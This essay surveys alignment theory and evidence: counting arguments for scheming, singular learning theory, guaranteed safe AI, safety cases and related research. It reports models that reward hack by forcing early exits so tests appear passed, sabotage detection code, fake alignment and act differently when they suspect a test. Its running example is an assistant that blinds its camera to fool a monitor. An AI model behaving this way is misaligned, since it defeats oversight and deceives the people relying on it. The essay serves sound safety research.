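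Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole disc. Similarly, the share of goals that are acceptable depends on how one describes goals, unless one knows how training selects them.

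In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Evan Hubinger replied that a counting argument should count the programs that implement rules, whereas the parody counts the rules themselves. Suppose a program has a million bits. Storing the training answers in a table takes 500,000 of them, and the rest can be anything, so there are $2^{500{,}000}$ such programs. A general method of addition takes only 1,000 bits, which leaves $2^{999{,}000}$ programs that use it. Programs that use the general method therefore outnumber those that store the answers by a factor of $2^{499{,}000}$, which is consistent with networks learning the general method in practice.

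This reply answers the parody, but it also changes the argument. A rule that needs fewer bits leaves more bits free, so more programs implement it, and counting programs amounts to favouring simple rules. One critic asked what counting then adds to the argument. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet anyone can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Similarly, the fact that most goals are unintended matters only if training doesn't strongly favour the intended one. Whether it does depends on which goals are simple for a network, and a few bits could decide the outcome either way, as with sincerity and pretence. Hubinger said that he had no "airtight mathematical argument" that deception is likely in neural networks. Others in the discussion doubted that the length of a program reveals much about networks.

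Belrose and Pope also object that networks may not have goals of the kind the argument counts. In their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people describe the result as a goal when that is convenient. Their example is a hospital system that asks a language model for operation plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Even if the system had a vast number of plans to choose from, they expect it would pick plans that exploit quirks of the rating program, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever, rather than plans to blackmail the administrator. This is plausible for a system that only filters suggestions but, as several of their critics pointed out, less reassuring for one that developers train directly to achieve results over long tasks.

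The parody shows that merely counting goals is a poor guide to what networks learn. It doesn't show that they learn the intended goal, because the new sums came from the same source as the 992 examples. The CoinRun agent also did well on new levels as long as the coin stayed where it had always been. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but refuting an argument for scheming doesn't justify so low a figure. They also give reasons, though only briefly, to think that training disfavours schemers. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

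### Singular learning theory

Both sides need an account of what training favours. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory provides one by measuring volumes of weight settings instead of counting rules. Many settings of a neural network's weights can produce the same behaviour. A learner that spreads its belief over all possible settings assigns a higher probability to a solution if more of those settings come close to it.

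The theory sums this up in a number $\lambda$, the learning coefficient. The volume of settings whose average error exceeds the solution's by less than a small amount $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$, so a low $\lambda$ means that many nearby settings do almost as well. In ordinary statistical models, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks it can be much lower, which is one way of explaining why a network with a billion weights may behave like a much simpler model. After $n$ examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

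$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L$ is the solution's average error on the data. The formula ignores smaller terms.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 20 for an assistant whose network has the camera goal and 22 for one whose network has the order goal (both numbers are invented). If both networks fit every evening equally well, the odds in favour of the camera goal are $n^2$ to 1 after $n$ evenings. More data of the same kind therefore makes the wrong goal more probable, and after 1,000 evenings the odds in its favour are a million to one.

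Suppose the owner arranges some evenings that separate the two goals, so that the average error of the camera goal is higher by 0.02. After 100 evenings, the camera goal is still favored by about 1,350 to 1. After 1,000, the order goal is favored by about 480 to 1. The switch happens fairly abruptly, at around 650 evenings, because the first term grows in proportion to $n$ and the second only with the logarithm of $n$.

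By 2026 the theory had a firm mathematical basis for Bayesian learners with a lot of data. Researchers had also estimated learning coefficients in small language models during training, and found that the coefficients changed as the models moved between stages of learning. This supports the idea that the data and the network's structure together determine which solution training finds. But ordinary training is not Bayesian learning, and how well the formula predicts the results of ordinary training is partly an empirical question. Researchers had also not shown how to calculate $\lambda$ for something like the order goal in a large network. The architectural argument still needs the premise that the intended goal has the lowest value of $nL + \lambda \ln n$. The theory makes this premise precise but does not yet provide a way to check it.

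### When cheating on tests spreads

Experiments on language models give evidence about systems much closer to the ones people use. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment on reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real programming environments from Anthropic's training where cheating was possible. One way to cheat was to make the program exit early so that the tests seemed to have passed.

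The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of attempts. Safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in similar chats, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it acted as an agent.

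When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The same conduct was rewarded with or without this message, so only the context differed. Similarly, an owner who approves of a room with the toys behind the sofa may teach the assistant different things depending on whether it was deceiving her or had been asked to hide them. Any argument about what teaching produces must therefore consider how the learner represents a lesson as well as which actions earn approval.

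The experiment is limited evidence about normal training, because the researchers chose environments they knew to be vulnerable and supplied information about how to exploit them. It does show that a flaw in one narrow part of the training signal can have effects far outside it. This makes small lapses more serious for Goertzel's premise that people teach human values consistently and thoroughly. The experiment also shows that training can generalise broadly, which would help a designer whose lessons were sound.

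### When a model recognises a test

Soares had argued that a system that models its observers has good reason to pass their tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, described a way to train models not to act covertly. Covert actions included secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test. The method taught models to read and reason about principles against such conduct before acting.

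Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When researchers varied this awareness, the models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested than when they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

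Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 1%. If it mistakes 10% of real use for a test, the rate in real use is 4.5%. Running more tests would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 4.5%. The sample bound has the same weakness, because tests and real use are different sources of cases if the model can tell them apart.

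A model's awareness of testing weakens any argument that infers a stable disposition from good conduct under observation, including the owner's inference from her 1,000 evenings. But it doesn't prove that the model has a hidden goal. People also drive more carefully when they see a police car, and most of them have no hidden goal.

### Training away ten known failures

The most encouraging results come from Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They asked whether AI agents could find ways to train other models to behave better. The study covered ten failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in small models with 2 to 7 billion weights.

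For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the score and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data. For a benchmark with a perfect score of 1, the measure of success was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

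$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall.

For each of the ten failures, the top method also outperformed the original model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the behaviour in almost every comparison in Petri, a set of automated conversations that try to provoke misconduct in newly invented situations. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

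The comparison with people is less fair than it seems, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Monitors also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly for repeating a run hoping for a luckier score, but none of these became a reported result.

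A system trained only to pass particular tests would probably have done worse on the unseen ones. The results therefore count against the view that training can never teach anything more general than its examples. They also show that training needs breadth, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark. Similarly, the CoinRun agent needed to see coins in more than one place. Developers now have good evidence that they can often reduce a failure if they can recognise and measure it.

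Some of the improvement may have come with a loss in the ability to follow instructions. Scores for that ability fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the test was too small to detect drops much smaller than 11 to 13 points.

In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Over about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to an alignment score of 65% in the Petri conversations, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model more aware of being tested, which partly addresses the problem that OpenAI and Apollo Research found.

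These scores measure behavior, so they can't distinguish a model that values honesty from one that has learned when dishonesty loses points. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their method needs a benchmark for each failure, and some failures may have none because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure.

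## Methods for linking proofs to real trained systems

Five lines of research try to go further than benchmarks by proving things about real systems, bringing theorems closer to those systems, or combining theorems with other evidence. They can be compared on one claim about the household assistant, that it will leave the living room orderly every evening of a week when its owner is away. The 1,000 evenings of teaching don't establish this, because an assistant with the button goal might not tidy and one with the camera goal could hang up its photograph.

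### Guaranteed safe AI

Engineers have to show that an aircraft or a medical device is safe before anyone relies on it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for at least as strict a standard for AI systems that could do comparable harm. They define "guaranteed safe AI" as any approach that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

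Without a world model, a verifier can only check how the assistant's outputs depend on its inputs, for instance that it never moves its arm above a certain speed. A guarantee that the toys end up in the box requires a model of the room, because the result depends on what the arm does to the toys.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide a strong guarantee. They say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate on similar roads is probably below one in a million miles. Even that estimate is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Reaching 95% confidence takes about three million failure-free miles, and the estimate stops applying if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridge-building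 as a precedent for doing better. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory.

They rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety it would give. These examples come from the bottom, middle and top of each ranking:

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
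| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | A panel of human judges | A logical formula in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

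In their view, a strong guarantee needs a verifier that can at least state, after a finite time, how much it has left unchecked.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model doesn't need to predict what a person will do if it includes everything the person might do and the verifier checks every case. Suppose the owner's nephew visits during her week away. He can take out at most 20 toys an evening, and the assistant has time to put away 30. The assistant can restore order whatever he does with the toys, so the proof doesn't require a prediction of his behavior. But the set of possibilities has to include what he actually does and still leave the assistant a way to succeed. If the set includes the nephew locking the assistant in a cupboard, no policy can meet the specification.

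The guarantee also depends on how often the world model is wrong. If that probability is at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy that provably meets the specification for $n$ steps will do so in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If the model has a 1% chance of error each evening, the room stays orderly all week with probability at least 93%. Over 1,000 evenings, that guaranteed probability falls to about 0.004%. A 95% guarantee over that period would require an error rate of no more than about one evening in 19,500.

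This method doesn't require the assistant to want order. Dalrymple and colleagues make no assumptions about how developers produced the underlying AI or whether anyone can interpret it. If a verifier with a good world model checks each plan before the assistant acts, it will reject the photograph and accept the tidying, so even an assistant with the camera goal will leave the room orderly if it acts at all. Of the six claims that a proof of value acquisition needs (definition, evidence, recovery, pursuit, transfer and implementation), the method makes pursuit unnecessary. It covers transfer and implementation to the extent that the world model and the verifier's description of the machine are accurate.

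Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how to define the intended values. In their example of a household robot, the specification consists of phrases such as cleaning rooms, organising items and ensuring that no harm comes to people. The owner could have written these phrases herself, but a verifier can't use them until somebody makes them exact. If the system instead learns the specification from her behaviour, it is also an open question whether her behaviour provides enough evidence and whether the system can recover the specification from it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains before learned rewards can be a reliable source of specifications, and that many of the same difficulties affect assistance games.

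### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that proofs about the physical world need both a complete set of symbolic rules and accurate data about starting conditions, and that nobody has either. He wrote that physics, chemistry and biology don't come close to providing such rules. He was puzzled that leading advocates of verification in AI safety had mostly dismissed these limits, which he said engineers have understood for decades. Both problems arise even in a living room. Whether a stack of books stays up depends on friction and on exactly where each book lies, and it is hard to measure either with a ceiling camera.

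Martinez Suñe replied that Dickson had described the approach unfairly, because it doesn't require a failure rate of zero. The specification can allow a small probability of harm, and the verifier can give something weaker than a strict proof. This matches the 2024 paper. Tolerating some failures also makes the rules much easier to supply. A model can include a rule that a stack of books falls over on at most one evening in 200, without describing friction. But someone has to establish that rate, probably by watching stacks of books, and the guarantee depends on the quality of those observations.

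Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of Dickson's objection. They argued that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also argued that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to prevent them. The first argument is persuasive, but the second is less so, because an AI needs to know only one way to cause harm, while a guarantee has to rule out every way. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can audit.

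Some critics think the obstacles are matters of principle. One is the undecidability of the halting problem, which means that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who had developed a related proposal with Max Tegmark, replied that nobody needs to verify software in general, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so no fast method is likely to work in every case. Omohundro's answer applies here too, since designers can choose the easy cases. But a large neural network is hardly an easy case, because training shapes it for performance and not for ease of proof.

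An advocate's essay, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, named Dickson's critique and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as the two most substantive. Hatfield-Dodds said that one group of proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly supported using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for AI safety work. He thought that developing only such software, and no generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive.

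The most relevant objection for value learning came from a reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology that is sure to include what people really do, or specify that an AI must not exploit that psychology. The nephew was easy to include because the proof considered only what he does to toys. If the assistant can talk to its owner, it may change what she wants, and a model that includes everything she might be persuaded of may be too broad to support any guarantee.

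Monitoring a running system can be useful even when its makers have a guarantee, because the guarantee may rest on assumptions that stop holding. In Dalrymple and colleagues' design for a self-driving car, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup with a more limited specification takes over if they don't. The household assistant could similarly stop moving furniture when its lens cracks. A sceptic called monitoring an excellent idea but argued that it would be pointless if the makers really had a guarantee, which overlooks this use.

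### Where ARIA's programme stands

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work of this kind through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme grew out of Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), which suggested combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency first dropped its plan to invest in specialised AI systems that would use its verification tools, and expanded the work on the tools instead. It then cancelled the second phase of its trials in physical settings and turned to cybersecurity.

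ARIA explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected. It had also hypothesised that developers might not make high-risk systems openly available, and had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to AI. It concluded that the hypothesis was false. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser.

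In August 2026, ARIA moved the programme into a research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The programme kept its full remit, and the move affected no active funding. ARIA now accepts proposals on a rolling basis from teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles and must state their assumptions about possible attacks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* still lists the control of physical systems and scientific modelling among possible applications. One existing team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

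The programme now focuses mainly on verifying what AI systems produce, such as software, control systems and models. This could help the household owner too. A proof that nobody can log in to the assistant without her password would rule out one way for her week away to go wrong, though it wouldn't show that the assistant tidies.

### Kosoy's idealised learners

In Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme, researchers seek guarantees about idealised learners that nobody has built, and leave engineers to approximate those learners later. One early result concerned a delegating learner that consults a sane adviser.

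That learner's guarantee applies only if one of its hypotheses is true. But an agent inside a world more complicated than itself can't have a complete description of that world among its hypotheses. From 2020, Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some regularities and leave the rest unspecified. The agent judges each policy by how well it is expected to do under the distribution in the set that is worst for it.

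For example, the assistant may be unable to predict how a draught moves papers around. It could still hypothesise that the room stays tidy with a probability between 0.9 and 1 if the window is shut, and between 0.3 and 1 if it is open. The hypothesis can be true even if the exact probabilities change every evening for reasons the assistant could never work out. The assistant shuts the window because the worst-case probability is then 0.9 rather than 0.3. In 2024 Kosoy proved regret bounds for a simple version of this problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and an adversary picks the result from the chosen option's set of possibilities.

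Kosoy has also proposed a way to infer what someone values. Roughly speaking, a utility function $U$ is a plausible goal for a person if it is simple and few other policies would have achieved it as well as hers did. Its weight is

$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr(\text{a random policy does at least as well by } U \text{ as she does})}$$

where $K(U)$ is the number of bits needed to describe $U$, and the random policy comes from a prior that favours simple ones.

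This handles the useless explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann found. Suppose the order goal takes 100 bits to describe, and a random policy would keep the room as orderly as the owner does with probability $2^{-300}$. The goal's weight is then $2^{200}$. The explanation that she wants nothing has a weight of no more than 1, because every policy does equally well. The explanation that she wants exactly what she does takes about as many bits to describe as her policy, say 5,000. A random policy matches hers with a probability of about $2^{-5000}$, so these cancel and the weight is again about 1. The goal of disorder has a weight far below 1, because almost any policy would make a bigger mess than she does.

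The formula works by assuming that people are good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann said a learner needs this kind of normative assumption. The assumption will make the formula misjudge habits that people regret. If a person's actions served an orderly room and a tidy image equally well, the data would still not distinguish the two goals.

A completed theory of this kind might show that an agent with suitable hypotheses and enough experience loses little, by the owner's values, during the week away. That one theorem would cover recovery and pursuit, and much of evidence and transfer. Implementation would remain open, because a trained network has no explicit list of hypotheses and performs no explicit worst-case calculation. To apply the theorem to a trained network, researchers would need a way to measure how far the network is from the ideal agent, and another theorem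 about agents that are only close to the ideal.

### Compact proofs about small networks

Researchers have already proved results about particular trained networks, though very small ones. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had learned to pick out the largest number in a short list. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers when each number can take 64 values. Running a network on all of them proves its accuracy, which averaged about 99.9% across the networks.

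A compact proof needs much less computation than trying every list because it uses an explanation of how the network works. Here the explanation is that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof can check how much more attention the network gives to larger numbers than to smaller ones and how reliably it copies each number, then combine the worst cases. One such proof needed roughly a millionth of the computation and guaranteed about 95% accuracy. Proofs that used even less computation guaranteed roughly 80% or less.

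Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. They found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and that more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. Readers don't have to trust the explanation, because an error in it loosens the bound without making the guarantee false.

The main obstacle is the small errors that the explanation doesn't account for. Suppose a network scores the right answer 5 points above any other, and 100 of these errors can each raise or lower that margin by 0.1. If they all lower it, they lower it by 10, so a worst-case proof can't guarantee the right answer. If they are unrelated, their total will typically be about 1, which is too small to change the answer.

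For the assistant, a compact proof might show that its network issues the right tidying commands for at least 95% of a specified set of camera images. Testing every image would be impossible, because even with only 1,000 pixels and 256 levels of brightness, there are about $10^{2408}$ images. The proof would apply to the actual weights, so it would cover part of implementation, and the set could include scenes from the week away. But if each evening were an independent draw from that set, a 95% success rate would give only about a 70% chance of seven good evenings in a row.

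A proof that the network issues the right commands depends on someone first stating which commands are right, and it doesn't show that those commands produce an orderly room. It also may not reveal the network's goal. If researchers could show that a part of the network represents order and controls the arm, that would be direct evidence about whether the network pursues order. Showing this for a household assistant would take a far more detailed explanation than the one for a network that picks the largest of four numbers.

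### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, hopes to replace worst cases like these with well-founded estimates. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the problem of formalising heuristic arguments. In a heuristic argument, one estimates a quantity from the structure people have noticed and assumes that things are independent until someone points out a connection.

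Mathematicians already use heuristic arguments like this to study prime numbers. Near a large number $n$, about one number in every $\ln n$ is prime. If the primality of $n$ and of $n+2$ were independent, there would be about 6,250 pairs of primes two apart below a million. They aren't independent, because if $n$ is odd, then so is $n+2$. Correcting for this and for similar connections involving 3, 5 and the other primes raises the estimate to about 8,250. The actual number is 8,169, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs. Unlike the conclusion of a valid proof, a heuristic estimate can change when the argument takes more into account.

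Researchers hope to use a neural network's weights, and an account of how the network works, to estimate how often it will behave in a particular way. This would be most useful for rare failures. If the assistant covers its lens on one evening in a million, 10,000 test evenings have only a 1% chance of showing it. An estimate based on the weights would not require anyone to observe the failure first.

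In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating how likely such rare outputs are in small language models. One method extrapolated from the model's typical internal activity, which is closer to the idea of a heuristic argument. The other searched for inputs that would produce the rare output. Both beat ordinary sampling, but the search worked better. This result is mildly disappointing for ARC's approach, which is meant to help where a search might miss the dangerous inputs.

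ARC also hopes that explanations of normal behaviour could help detect abnormal behaviour. On an ordinary evening with the assistant, the image looks tidy because the toys are in their box. If the image looks tidy during the week away because a photograph is hanging in front of the lens, the usual explanation doesn't apply, so a monitor could raise an alarm without anyone having to define tidiness. But a new toy box might also set off the alarm, so someone still has to judge which changes matter.

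The 2022 paper left a general method for producing such estimates as an open problem. Even with one, the claim about the week away would have an estimated probability rather than a guaranteed minimum. The presumption of independence is also riskiest if a network conceals what it is doing, because some apparent coincidences may then be part of its plan. This approach addresses implementation and part of transfer, but definition, evidence and recovery need other methods.

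### Safety cases

Someone deciding whether to use a real system can't wait for a complete proof. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, which can be a theorem, an experiment or an expert's judgement.

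The owner could make such a case for her week away. Three hundred trial weeks without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the assistant fails in at most about 1% of weeks like those. If she added a monitor that misses one failure in 100, and its misses were independent of the failures, trouble would go unnoticed in at most one week in 10,000. But the assistant could put a photograph in front of the lens instead of tidying, which would also defeat a monitor that relies on the same camera. If that happened in one week in 1,000, unnoticed trouble would be about eleven times as common as she had calculated.

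In 2025 Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sketched a safety case in which theory plays an important part. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. Developers would train the agent to be honest through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge picks the winner.

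Debate can make checking much easier. If the owner is away and asks whether the room is tidy, a neighbour might have to check 50 places where toys could be hidden. But if one system says the room is tidy and another says there are toys behind the sofa, the neighbour only has to look behind the sofa. Geoffrey Irving and others proved an idealised version of this in 2018. If both sides argue perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial computation can correctly decide any question that a computer could answer with polynomial memory, however long it took.

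The AISI sketch rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate; being good at debate means that it is mostly honest; it won't become much less honest during use, because training continues; and the setting can tolerate some errors. Theorems about debate mainly support the claim that good debaters are honest. Whether the agent becomes good at debate depends on training, since it might avoid trying arguments that would improve its debating. Buhl and colleagues listed open problems to solve before the argument would be convincing. AISI had earlier cautioned against expecting high confidence from its 2024 sketches, and said that most of the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments.

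A successful debate would give the owner better evidence. She would know if the room was a mess, but an honest assistant might still leave it that way. The sketch also requires a definition only of honesty, not of everything people value. Honesty is easier to define, though many questions about it remain open.

Developers have begun to use the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

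OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They apply to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flawed tasks, and should track whether models recognise that they are being tested. According to Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must write a dissent that looks for flaws in each safety case, the training team must respond, and any senior reviewer can veto the training run.

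In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that following the whole list would greatly improve on current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about the reliance on enumerating risks. Provably secure encryption had a similar problem, because attackers used methods that the proofs had left out.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on restricting what models can access. Its case for safe training therefore has to show that little harm would follow if the model hasn't acquired the intended values, rather than show that it has.

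Outside reviewers have already found weak points in such arguments. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Before the review, a safety case that assumed complete monitoring would have relied on a false premise.

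thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first question is the most relevant to value learning because it concerns what training rewarded. Even if Apollo found no incentive to subvert safeguards, that would not show which goal the model had learned.

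### Will theory stay too far from practice?

There is a strong argument that theorems will have little effect on the systems people build. The largest idealised learners exist only on paper, and the compact proofs concern networks that compare a few numbers. The methods also depend on one another. Guaranteed safe AI needs a specification, which a theory of value learning might provide. Kosoy's theory would need a way to verify that a real network resembles its ideal agent. A compact proof might help with that, but it also needs a specification of what the network should do.

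Theorists are also short of time. ARIA's programme had to change direction because AI advanced faster than its planners expected. OpenAI's guidelines for current training rely on tests, containment, monitoring and vetoes. Faster progress in AI might speed up the mathematics too, but a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argued that most of the proposed work needs AI so capable that the plan would come too late to matter. The commenter thought AI could still help secure ordinary software.

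Defenders of theory can reply that even a partial theorem is useful because it exposes false assumptions early. For example, Marklund and colleagues' theorem showed the danger of confusing means with ends without anyone having to build a powerful system that made that mistake.

Developers can also use theorems to identify what they need to measure. The standard guarantee about learning from examples fails if a model can tell tests from real use, so developers have a reason to check whether it can, as OpenAI's guidelines now recommend.

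This reply is convincing for assumptions that somebody has written down, but a theorem doesn't reveal possibilities that its model leaves out. Finding a false assumption also doesn't supply a true one to replace it. An owner preparing for her week away would gain more from some trial runs and a neighbour with a key than from any theorem now available. The theorems are more useful to the designer of her next assistant, who can learn from them before any teaching starts that approval from a button won't be enough.
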